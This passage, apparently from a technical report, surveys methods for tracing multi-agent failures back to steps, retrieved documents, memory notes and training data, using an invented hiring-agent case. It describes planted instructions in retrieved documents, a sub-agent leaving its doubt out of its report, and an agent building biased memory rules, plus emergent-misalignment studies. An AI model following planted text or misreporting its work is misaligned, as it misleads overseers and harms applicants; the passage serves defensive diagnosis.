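*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best later step scores on Who&When. The table gives accuracy in percent for systems that didn't know the right answer to the task:

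| System | Agent, software-designed teams | Step, software-designed teams | Agent, human-designed team | Step, human-designed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 60.3 | 5.6 | 39.5 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 19.0 |
| AgenTracer | 63.7 | 37.3 | 63.8 | 20.7 |
| Opus 5, reading step by step | 54.4 | 42.4 | 58.6 | 25.9 |
| Opus 5 with influence graphs | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

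Another method, CHIEF, has a higher agent score than the influence graphs for the human-designed team, at 72.4%, and the same step score. AgenTracer's training made Qwen3-8B much better at finding the step, but Opus 5 later did better still without special training. For the human-designed team, the influence graphs were correct on 17 of 58 runs, two more than Opus 5 alone.

In tests on all 184 runs, *DeFA* (2026) found that a simple step-by-step method identified the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases and came within three steps in about 60%. Even when it misses the exact step, such a method could help an investigator choose a few steps to test by replay.

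In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators marked every mistake they saw, rather than a single decisive error, in 148 traces of agents researching questions and repairing software. They found 841. Models then had to identify the type and location of each mistake. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy of 11%. TRAIL doesn't test whether a model can identify the responsible agent, and newer models may well do better. Faults in the annotations could also lower the scores. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found that TRAIL's annotators had sometimes marked an error at the tool call and sometimes at the model call, even for related problems.

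### Why annotators disagree about the decisive step

In the hiring run, a correction at any of three steps might have saved applicant 117. The main agent could have included "Leeds" in its request, the sub-agent could have passed on its doubt, or the main agent could have compared the report with the application. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the request is decisive only because it came first, so the main agent is responsible. Many people would blame the sub-agent, which recorded the doubt in its notes but left it out of its report.

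Other papers, such as *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), define the decisive step as the one at which the failure becomes unrecoverable. The hiring agent could have rechecked the certificate at any time before it delivered the shortlist, so by this definition the decisive step is the last one.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the disagreement by having three experts independently mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. The experts had different ideas of how the agents should have worked. For instance, one might expect a web search first, while another would accept starting with code.

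People agree much more on the kind of failure. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators sorted failures on a software benchmark into categories with a kappa of 0.929, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

In and colleagues argue that models look worse than they are when a benchmark accepts only one answer. They had models rank the suspicious steps and compared the rankings with the experts' votes. Five of the six models did far better than random rankings on both kinds of team, and combining models from different developers improved the rankings further. Random ranking is an easy baseline, though, and a fixed rule that favours certain positions in the run might also have beaten it.

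### What the benchmarks leave out

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested such rules. It studied 596 failures by a customer-service agent for a simulated airline and shop, checking after each step whether the correct actions could still produce the right database entries. Only 66 failures (11.1%) had a step that made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early, and the step where it stopped was labeled as the failure. A rule that always names the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on three of the test sets, even though it ignores what happened in each step.

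For the human-designed team in Who&When, the benchmark's own best step score was 8.8%, below the 12% from always naming the last step. For the software-designed teams, always naming the first step scores about 16%, so a fixed guess does not explain the 55.2% from influence graphs.

*Who&When Pro*, a larger successor, has 12,326 failed runs. Each was made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators kept only the errors that turned success into failure, so they know where each fault began. *CoEvo-RSI* leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because systems already find nearly all the errors in them.

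But inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that saw only the wording of one step at a time. It found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps in the two *Who&When Pro* systems that record the agent's reasoning. In one of those systems, the recorded reasoning stopped right after the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

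AFTraj is a benchmark that mixes inserted and natural failures. A word-based classifier beat GPT-4.1 on the inserted failures, 65.7% to 48.1%. But on the natural failures, which are the kind an investigator of a real complaint will face, the classifier scored 20.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.5%.

All these benchmarks also start from runs already known to have failed, and detecting failures is itself hard. One language model that Naagarajan and Streif used as a judge labeled 99% of runs as failures. They built a better detector from the agent model's internal activity, but if 1% of runs fail and the detector flags 10% of the successful ones, only about 6% of the runs it flags have failed.

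Applicant 117's rejection is even harder to trace, because there is no answer key for who belonged on the shortlist. The investigator would first have to decide how the application should have been assessed. The cause may also lie outside the steps. If training gave the model a bias against career gaps, that bias could affect every judgement in the run, and an investigator who blamed one step would miss it.

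## Tracing documents and memories the agent read

The hiring agent ordered a certificate check because the criteria it retrieved required a payroll certificate as well as five years' experience. The recruiter had dropped the certificate requirement on 1 October, six days before the run, but the agent's search still returned the old version. To find out whether this mattered to applicant 117, an investigator has to answer four separate questions:

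| Question | Evidence | Answer for the old criteria |
|---|---|---|
| What did the search return? | Retrieval log | Version 3, ranked first |
| What did the model read? | Saved context | Both requirements |
| What supports the stated reason? | Comparison of the texts | The five-year minimum |
| What changed the output? | Experiment | Unknown until tested |

Software can record the answers to the first two questions, but someone has to infer the other two afterwards.

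### What the search returned and what the model read

A search index holds a processed copy of the documents, usually in short passages. In many systems, a model converts each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the query. If someone edits a document, the index keeps the old text until its next update. The log must therefore record the index version, the version of the model that produced the numbers, the exact query, and the ranked results with a hash of each passage.

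Here is an invented log for the query "payroll manager selection criteria", on an index built on 28 September:

| Rank | Passage | Version | Hash | Score | In the context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiring criteria | 3 | 4c1e | 0.91 | Yes |
| 2 | Interview guide | 1 | a07d | 0.74 | First 900 characters |
| 3 | Pay scales | 6 | 19b2 | 0.52 | No |

The hash 4c1e matches version 3 of the criteria, not version 4, which the recruiter saved on 1 October. Logging results that never reached the model, like the third one here, helps identify the cause. If version 4 had been in third place, the ranking would be at fault. Since it appears nowhere in the results, the index is probably out of date.

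The last column matters because the software often shortens what it retrieves. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a question-answering system that retrieves ten passages per question but puts at most 900 characters of each into the prompt. It saves its index and a report of the retrieved passages for every answer. It also merged 464,067 duplicate passages but kept links to each copy's source. An operator with copies of old criteria in two folders would need such links to find both, because deleting one leaves the other searchable.

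A list of citations is a poor substitute for this log. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), agents in real use cited between 1.7% and 34.0% of the web addresses their searches returned, depending on the platform. Up to 5% of the addresses they cited came from the model's own memory, so those pages wouldn't appear in a retrieval log.

### Correct citations that the model did not use

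The agent's citation is correct, because the criteria support its finding of insufficient payroll experience. But if the memory note caused the rejection and the model found the cited passage afterward to justify it, the passage didn't affect the decision.

Wallat and colleagues suggest checking a citation by altering the relevant information in the cited document. A model that relied on that information should change its statement or turn to other evidence. The investigator could lower the minimum experience in the criteria from five years to three and rerun the agent. If the agent still cites the criteria and reports insufficient experience, the original citation is suspect.

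In their own test with planted words, the 57% figure applied to passages that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited. With random passages, the model cited the altered text in only 12% of cases. Khan and Bhuyan point out that such tests can be read another way. A model told to answer from the passages could be following instructions when it cites the altered one, since the added words are in it. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation applies.

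Faizan and Alharthi measured separately whether documents supported an answer and whether the model used them. Over 7,405 questions, their system's citations scored 71.55% for agreement with the documents human annotators marked as supporting the answer, although only 53.53% of its answers were correct. To measure use, they removed one passage at a time and compared the new answer and citations with the originals. In the one case they describe in detail, the model correctly answered that two film directors had the same nationality. One passage it cited had little influence on the output, while seven it hadn't cited had more.

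That case is weaker evidence than it sounds. The measure counts changed words, so a rephrased answer with the same meaning counts as influence. A passage also qualifies as influential if its score reaches the median for that question, so about half the passages will usually qualify by definition. The team didn't run the removals on the full set of questions because each question would have needed about 11 passes through the model.

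Larger studies also find a gap between citation and use. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) examined about 160,000 citation records and classed 32.5% as nominal, meaning the answer made no substantive use of the source. This method compares texts, so it can't detect a source that influenced an answer without leaving a trace in the wording. A model's written reasoning is also a weak guide to which sources influenced its answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed news articles one at a time from a forecasting model's prompt. Over 1,303 comparisons, the change in the forecast correlated at only 0.215 with the change in the reasoning.

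When several documents support the same fact, a page's layout can affect which one gets cited. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested this on 113 pairs of web pages that supported the same fact and that an agent running on GPT-5.4 had retrieved in the same search. The model rewrote its answer with one page in the pair formatted either as plain prose or with headings and lists. The structured version received 0.5 more citations per answer on average, while citations of the other page stayed about the same. When the model rewrote an answer from identical input, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a page changed.

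### ContextCite, step by step

Removing one passage at a time takes a pass through the model for every passage. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate all the effects together from a smaller number of passes:

1. Divide the context into sources, such as sentences or whole documents.
2. Remove a random set of sources, giving each one an even chance of staying.
3. Calculate how likely the model is to write its original statement from what remains. The model doesn't have to write anything new, because this probability is the product of the probabilities of the statement's tokens.
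4. Repeat with other random sets, at least 32 times in the published tests.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which sources were present.

The fitted model has this form:

```
log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d
```

Here p is the probability of the original statement, and v₁ is 1 if the first source stayed and 0 if it was removed. The weight w₁ is that source's score. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds because p must stay between 0 and 1, while a sum of weights can take any value.

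The fitting method, lasso, penalises large weights, so a source gets a score of zero unless it clearly improves the predictions. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences. On three sets of tasks and two small models, ContextCite with 32 removals did at least as well as the alternatives the team tried, including removing sources one by one.

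For the hiring agent, random removal would delete about half of the 240 applications each time, which would change the shortlist simply because applicants were missing. The investigator should keep all the applications and treat only the criteria, the memory note and the certificate report as removable. With up to 50,000 tokens in the final context, 32 passes would process at most 1.6 million tokens.

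The investigator also has to test the first text in which the decision appears, which may be in the model's reasoning, because ContextCite calculates the probability of a statement given everything the model wrote before it. If the agent first lists the five successful names and then writes that applicant 117 is unsuccessful, the second statement is almost certain whatever the criteria are.

The linear form also assumes that the effects of the sources add up. Suppose the certificate requirement and the mistaken report lead to a rejection only in combination. The table compares invented probabilities with the best linear fit, leaving out the lasso penalty:

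| Certificate requirement | Mistaken report | Actual probability of rejection | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Present | Removed | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Removed | Present | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Removed | Removed | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The fit correctly gives the two sources equal scores but underestimates how much removing just one would have helped. A probability can also be low only because the model would have worded the rejection differently. ContextCite is therefore better for choosing which sources to test by replay than for measuring their effect on the decision.

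### Faster methods for long contexts

ContextCite becomes slow and less accurate when the context runs to thousands of words. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches in stages instead. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it scores ten groups of 20, keeps the best five groups, splits each in half and scores the halves. It repeats this until each group contains a single passage, which takes about six rounds.

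Other methods use attention weights, which show how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it writes. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduced AT2, which learns in advance which of these weights predict the effect of removing a source, so it doesn't have to remove sources again for every answer. In *AttnTrace* (2025), Wang, Geng and colleagues average only the five highest weights in each passage, because most of the others are noise. They repeat this on 30 random subsets of the context, because attention is spread across passages when several have the same effect.

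They compared the methods on contexts into which they had planted either an instruction or false facts. Each method picked five passages, and precision is the share of its picks that contained planted text:

| Method | Precision, planted instruction | Precision, planted false facts | Seconds per answer, planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own citations | 0.22 | 0.74 | 2.2 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.24 | 192.1 |
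| Keeping one passage at a time | 0.94 | 0.87 | 4.2 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.83 | 410.7 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 2.6 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.89 | 403.7 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.96 | 21.7 |

Removing one passage at a time did badly because the tests used several planted texts, each of which could be enough on its own to produce the output. Keeping one passage at a time is fast and did surprisingly well, but it would fail for applicant 117 if the rejection needed both the certificate requirement and the report. The comparison comes from the AttnTrace paper itself, and these figures cover a single small model. Planted text also has an unusually strong effect, so the methods may be less accurate on ordinary documents like the old criteria.

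The best method also depends on the purpose. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), ContextCite was best at predicting the effect of removing random sets of passages. AttriBoT, a faster approximation of removing passages one by one (*AttriBoT*, 2024), was best at finding the single passage whose removal mattered most. No method's scores did better than guessing at separating passages that gave the model new information from passages that repeated what it already knew. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) examines how few passes are needed to approximate every passage's individual effect with a mathematical guarantee.

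Most of these methods need token probabilities or attention weights, which companies often withhold. The usual workaround is to feed the saved context and answer to an open model. AttnTrace used a small Llama model this way and found 92% of the passages with planted instructions behind GPT-5's answers. An instruction that affects one model will probably affect another, but a memory note that slightly lowers an applicant's ranking in the original model may have no effect on the substitute.

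### Following a claim back through several steps

An agent's final answer often draws on its own earlier summaries. If the investigator applies ContextCite to the shortlist, the sub-agent's message may score highest without any sign that it came from a stranger's profile.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) deals with this by repeating the attribution. The program finds up to three earlier messages that best account for a claim, then does the same for each of those messages until it reaches something a user or the operator wrote. When it reaches a tool result, it follows the recorded link to the call that produced the result.

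In one example, an airline's agent told a customer that travel insurance would provide a full refund. A single round of attribution pointed to the cancellation confirmation, which didn't mention insurance. Repeated rounds found the customer's health reason and the insurance entry in an earlier tool result.

On a set of airline and shop conversations, repetition raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87% on average for the two best scoring methods. The links in between were less reliable, and the best result on those conversations was 62.8% on a measure that combines missed and false links. Language models also produced the reference answers, while people reviewed a sample and settled the worst disagreements. A high score therefore shows agreement with a careful reading of the conversation, and the investigator would still need a replay to establish a cause. The tests didn't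 cover teams of agents or memories from earlier sessions, and the hiring case involves both.

### Tracing a bad output to a planted document

Somebody may plant a document where an agent will find it in order to change what the agent does. To trace a bad output to its source, the investigator ranks the passages in the saved context by their influence on that output and reads the top few. The investigator has to read them because a method that always returns five passages will do so even when nobody has planted anything. The source may also be innocent. TracLLM gives the example of Google's AI search summary suggesting glue for pizza sauce, which came from a joke on Reddit.

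An investigator can check the suspected passages by removing them and running the model again. In one of AttnTrace's tests, removing the five highest-scoring passages cut the success rate of planted instructions from 77% to 1%. In a realistic case, AttnTrace took 36 seconds to find an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in an 18,350-word research paper.

The retrieval log is more useful here than the model's own account of which passage it used, which is unreliable because the planted text can include an instruction to cite something else. Once the investigator has the passage's hash, they can search the log to find when the passage entered the index and which other runs read it. The same search would identify everyone the agent assessed under the old hiring criteria.

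### Memory that lasts from one run to the next

A memory note needs a fuller record than a document because the agent may have written the note itself. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) labels each item with its origin (such as a document, a conversation or an inference), a creation time that can't be changed, and a pointer to the evidence. The pointer may lead through several summaries before it reaches the original material. An investigator also needs to know what a note replaced and whether the note is still valid. *MoM* (2026), short for "Memory of Memory", describes a system that works out both from a ledger of sources and changes.

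For the note about career gaps, the record might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | People with long gaps between jobs tend to leave early |
| Written by | Shortlisting agent, at the end of a March recruitment |
| Origin | Inference |
| Evidence | Files of two former employees |
| Replaced | "Two hires with career gaps left within a year; one moved abroad" |
| Read by | 14 later runs |

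The earlier wording shows how little evidence there was. It also shows that one of the two people had left for a reason that may have been unrelated to the gap.

A note like this can influence later notes without anyone repeating the original mistake. In April, the agent reads it, rejects three applicants with gaps and writes in a new note that it avoided three people who were likely to leave early. In June, it combines the two notes into a firmer rule. The rule now seems to rest on five people, although only two ever worked for the company. And because the agent no longer shortlists anyone with a gap, no new employee can prove the rule wrong.

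According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, sources usually get lost during summarising, which can make repeated claims look like independent confirmation. Linking every new note to the notes it came from fixes this. An investigator can then follow the June rule back to two files and count those files rather than the notes in between.

*MemLineage* (2026) uses such links to control what an agent does. It protects each entry cryptographically and carries a trust label from the entry to anything a model derives from it, including in later sessions. The software can refuse a sensitive action if its justification traces back to an untrusted source. This adds less than a millisecond per operation, but a full statistical comparison and tests against attackers who adapt to the defence have not yet been done. The system might not have helped applicant 117, because the career-gap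 note came from the company's own files, which it would probably have trusted.

To correct the note, the operator has to follow the links forwards as well. Deleting only the March entry would leave the June rule in place, and the agent would keep rejecting people with gaps. The operator should withdraw or rewrite every note that depends on the March one, then replay the 14 runs that read it to see whose results change. If one of the former employees asks for their data to be erased, the operator may also have to remove personal details from those notes.

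## Tracing behaviour back to training data

Suppose the operator withdraws the memory note, corrects the certificate report, updates the criteria and replays the run. The agent still ranks applicants with career gaps below similar applicants without them, although its context no longer mentions gaps. The tendency probably comes from training, and it does not appear in the trace of the run in which the agent rejected applicant 117.

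The link between behaviour and training data is the hardest to trace because the data affect behaviour only through the model's weights. During training, the model predicts each next token of a text, and the software adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. After a vast number of adjustments, each weight reflects many texts, and the finished model contains no record of which ones.

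Training also has stages. Pre-training uses a huge amount of general text, while fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples to teach the model how to respond. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, whose training data are public, used 4.6 trillion tokens for pre-training and 1.6 billion for everything after the model's basic training. A bias against career gaps could come from thousands of web pages of job-hunting advice or from a few hundred fine-tuning examples.

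### Searching for matching text

The most direct method is to look for the model's own words in its training data. OLMoTrace, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, does this in five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the stretches least likely to occur by chance, which are usually long or contain rare words. For an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps 23.
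3. Fetch up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap, and combine extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the whole prompt and answer.

The index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the program can look up a phrase the way a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. Searching all 4.6 trillion tokens took an average of 4.5 seconds per answer.

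When the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the system found web pages with the same words, which a user could open and check. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating such pages as causes of the answer. The model may have learned the fact from other pages that worded it differently. The search also fails when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking* (2026) tested the system on computer code with the variables renamed. It did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages of more than 15 it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did.

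For applicant 117, a search for "insufficient payroll experience" would probably return many recruitment pages, whether or not any of them affected the decision. A text search would be even less useful for investigating the career gap, because the agent's stated reason doesn't mention it.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had counted for slightly more in training:

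```
influence of z on φ = − ∇φ(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ)
```

Here z is the training example, θ stands for the finished model's weights, and φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-odds of rejecting applicant 117. The loss, ℓ, measures how badly the model predicts the example. The formula has three parts:

- The query gradient, ∇φ(θ), gives the rate at which φ would rise as each weight increased.
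- The training-example gradient, ∇ℓ(z, θ), gives the same information for the loss on z. Training lowers the loss, so it moves the weights in the opposite direction, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
- The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the push from one example into a shift in the weights. The shift is large where the loss is nearly flat and small where the other examples hold the weights in place.

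For a model with a single parameter, a query gradient of 0.5, a Hessian of 2 and a training-example gradient of −4, the influence is −0.5 × ½ × (−4) = 1, so giving the example more weight would make rejection more likely. If the Hessian is that of the average loss over 1,000 training examples, removing this one reduces its weight by 1/1,000 and lowers φ by about 0.001.

Some papers leave out the minus sign because they predict the effect of removing an example rather than giving it more weight. An auditor therefore has to check which convention a set of scores follows before interpreting their signs.

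The exact formula is unworkable for a large model. With 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compare three shortcuts, all of which also compress the gradients:

- Gradient similarity leaves out H and checks only whether the two gradients point in similar directions.
- TrackStar estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together.
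- K-FAC treats each layer of the model separately and approximates its curvature with two much smaller matrices.

Even rougher methods may be enough for ranking examples. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) left out the curvature and used gradients from only the model's last four blocks of layers. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Their scores can rank examples for removal but don't predict how much removing them would change the behaviour.

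### Do the scores find the right data?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or supported a particular fact. For the cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they checked whether the sentences ranked among the ten most influential. For one pattern, as in "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten were the right kind of sentence. The best figure was 35% for facts and 30% for reflexives such as "himself", although for reflexives an ordinary word search found the relevant sentences perfectly.

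The other sentences in the top ten may still have been relevant. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and a model may pick up part of its answer from such sentences. Removing the sentences that supported a fact lowered overall accuracy by only three or four percentage points, so the models often had other evidence to learn from.

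*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, which the model couldn't have learned anywhere else. TRAK, a widely used influence method, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each fact appeared in 50. EK-FAC, a close relative of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. The methods averaged their scores over every token in a document, so the few tokens that stated the fact had little effect on the document's score. Scoring each token with a different loss and keeping only the highest scores raised the share of right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

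A prejudice against career gaps is likely to resemble the harder case, in which thousands of documents repeat the same idea in different words. Word search did well on the invented facts because they had distinctive names, which a prejudice lacks.

### Checking the scores by retraining

The third method is to leave out some data, retrain the model and measure the difference. This tests the counterfactual directly, but retraining once for every example is impractical. Researchers usually remove random groups of examples instead, retrain without each group, and compare the results with the changes predicted from the influence scores. They measure the match with a rank correlation, where 1 means that the predicted order of the groups was exactly right and 0 means that it was no better than chance.

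Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, greatly improved the predictions by calculating influence through the whole training process. The ordinary formula uses only the finished weights and assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which it rarely has. MAGIC starts from the behaviour of the finished model and works back through each update, adding up how much each example contributed. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested a cheaper method that also follows the updates, and Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tried MAGIC on models they trained from scratch:

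| Source | Model | Training covered by the prediction | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B | Fine-tuning | 0.97 |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-2 | Further pre-training | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama 3.2-1B | Fine-tuning | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| Lee and colleagues | 152 million weights | Windows of 100 steps | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues | 86 million weights | Entire training run | 0.17 to 0.22 |

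The tests differ in what they removed, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. MAGIC's 0.97 is for removing a random 1% of the data, and its accuracy falls as the share grows. Deng and colleagues removed one example from one update. Their results were better at low learning rates, which make each update smaller, and much worse when the method didn't account for the kind of optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) used in training.

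The last row is the most relevant to a bias that built up during pre-training. In that run, the numbers in the backward calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% multiplies a number by more than 10⁵², and almost 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting their size gave usable numbers but not accurate predictions. At present, influence scores are much more credible for a short fine-tuning run than for a whole pre-training run. All the models in the table are also small by commercial standards.

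Lee and colleagues also found that the ranking of individual pieces of text didn't carry over to another run with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser (correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09), but patterns by type of data did. When they removed worked arithmetic examples from a model that was starting to learn two-step sums, it solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. An investigator can therefore name a kind of training data with more confidence than a single document.

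Retraining a model without one kind of data raises the share of everything else, so the result should be compared with a model that lost the same amount of data at random. Removing data can also affect the model's other answers. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, a model trained without the sentences about Warsaw sometimes got better at naming Prague as the Czech capital, because Warsaw no longer competed as an answer. Since training twice on the same data can give different models, the investigator must either average over several runs or fix the starting weights and the order of the data.

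Tracing behaviour back to training data takes a lot of computing, even for research models. MAGIC takes three to five times as much computing as training the model, and it has to repeat the calculation for each behaviour. Checking influence scores by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data. If the operator and applicant 117 ever argue over attribution scores, they should agree on the method and a retraining check before either sees the results.

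### From one sentence to a general tendency

To trace a tendency, the investigator needs a φ that measures it across many outputs. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) did this for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly on other subjects too. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to a set of broader questions were then harmful or otherwise misaligned.

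A separate model scored ten answers to each of 44 questions. Each answer's weight in the query gradient was its score minus the average score for that question. The gradient therefore reflected how the bad answers differed from the good ones, not what they had in common, such as being in English.

The team then removed a fifth of the data in different ways and retrained the model 12 times for each. Removing examples at random hardly changed the rate of bad answers. Removing those with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing those with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The scores clearly contained information about the cause, but the highest-scoring fifth was far from the whole cause. A random 5% of the examples produced about as much misbehaviour as the full set, so the examples left after any of these removals could still cause it.

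The investigator could adapt this to the hiring agent by using pairs of applications that differ only in whether they contain a career gap. Here φ would be the average difference in score between the two versions. Using only applicant 117's score as φ would also pick up training data about payroll, certificates and everything else in the application.

Reddy and colleagues used gradient scores to find fine-tuning examples that made models less safe. They removed the highest-scoring 20% of a public dataset and retrained three families of models on the rest. An automated attack that tries to make models answer harmful requests then succeeded up to 22% less often. The removed data included failed tool calls and arithmetic problems told as stories, which a reviewer would have had little reason to suspect. Most of the team works at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation and so has an interest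 in the result.

Tracing a tendency back to pre-training is less certain. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) searched for pre-training documents linked to the features behind such misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on the human-written documents it found did not reproduce the behaviour, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from the same material did shift it. So a document can be about the right subject and still not be enough to cause the behaviour.

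A clean screening report does not rule out the training data as the cause of a behaviour. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can pass an automated screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Why the rest of the data matters

The effect of an example can also depend on what else is in the training set. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some data had little effect on a model trained on them alone, but a strong effect when the team added ordinary data of a similar kind. They used small models and purpose-built data, so it isn't clear how often this happens in commercial training.

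Suppose a fine-tuning set contains a group of one client's past rejections and a larger group of ordinary hiring decisions. These invented results show how many points the model then deducts for a career gap:

| Client's rejections | Ordinary decisions | Points deducted |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | Left out | 1 |
| Included | Left out | 2 |
| Left out | Included | 1 |
| Included | Included | 12 |

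The client's rejections add one point when tested alone, so an auditor who ran only that test might pass them as harmless. In the full set they add 11. The ordinary decisions add nothing alone and 10 points in the full set, although there may be nothing wrong with any of them. The two full-set effects add up to more than the combined effect, as happens when a replay needs both of two items, so they can't serve as shares of the blame.

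An influence score is valid only for training sets close to the one on which it was calculated. A developer that changes its data mix has to recalculate the scores. The developer also can't show that a batch of data is harmless by scoring each example before adding it, or by summing the separate scores afterwards. A safer test is to retrain the model with the suspected groups left out, both separately and together.

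### What the operator can do with a closed model

Text matching needs the whole training set, influence functions also need the weights, and retraining also needs the training code and computing power. With a closed model, only the model company has all of these. If the operator had trained its own adapter on past hiring decisions, it could retrain the adapter without the suspected ones, but the manifest for applicant 117's run lists no adapter.

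The operator can start with whatever documentation the company provides about its training data, looking for the sources, collection dates, filters, and who wrote or rated the fine-tuning examples. The operator can also ask whether those examples included CVs or hiring decisions, and whether the company tested for bias against career gaps. This information may rule out a source, such as a page published after the last collection date, but it can't show that a listed source caused the tendency.

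The operator can also compare model versions. It could take 200 applications, make one copy of each with a fourteen-month gap and one without, and ask each version of the model to choose between them. The memory note should be absent, and the order of the two copies should vary. Closing a gap always adds something to an application, so the test should close it in several ways, such as with a longer earlier job or an unrelated one. The results might be:

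| Model version | Chose the copy without a gap |
|---|---|
| model-A-0915 (Tuesday) | 104 of 200 |
| model-A-1006 (Wednesday) | 148 of 200 |

The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 31. Tuesday's version shows no clear preference, while Wednesday's tends to mark down gaps. New training data could explain the change, but so could a different training method, a hidden setting or a change to the serving software. If both versions had shown the same preference, the operator would know only that the preference was at least as old as the September version.

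Tracing the same behaviour in an open model is a weak substitute for tracing it in the agent's own model. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from one model helped somewhat in filtering another model's data, but worked best on the model that produced them. The open model may also have learned to mark down career gaps from different data than the agent's model did.

The paired test can still help applicant 117 by showing that Wednesday's model tends to count a career gap against people, even if nobody knows which training data caused this. To find out, the operator would have to send the pairs to the model company and ask it to run the attribution on its own data. The company could keep the data private and still report which kinds scored highest, and whether retraining without them reduced the preference.

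## Identifying the objective behind an action

Replay may show that the mistaken certificate report led the agent to reject applicant 117. But the application listed a certificate, and the agent could have ordered a second check. The remedy depends on why it didn't. If the agent was hurrying because the operator told it to, the operator can change that instruction. If it was avoiding people with career gaps and used the report as an excuse, telling it to take more time won't help the next applicant with a gap.

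### Where an objective can come from

A trace has no separate entry for the agent's objective. In the hiring run, it could have come from any of six sources:

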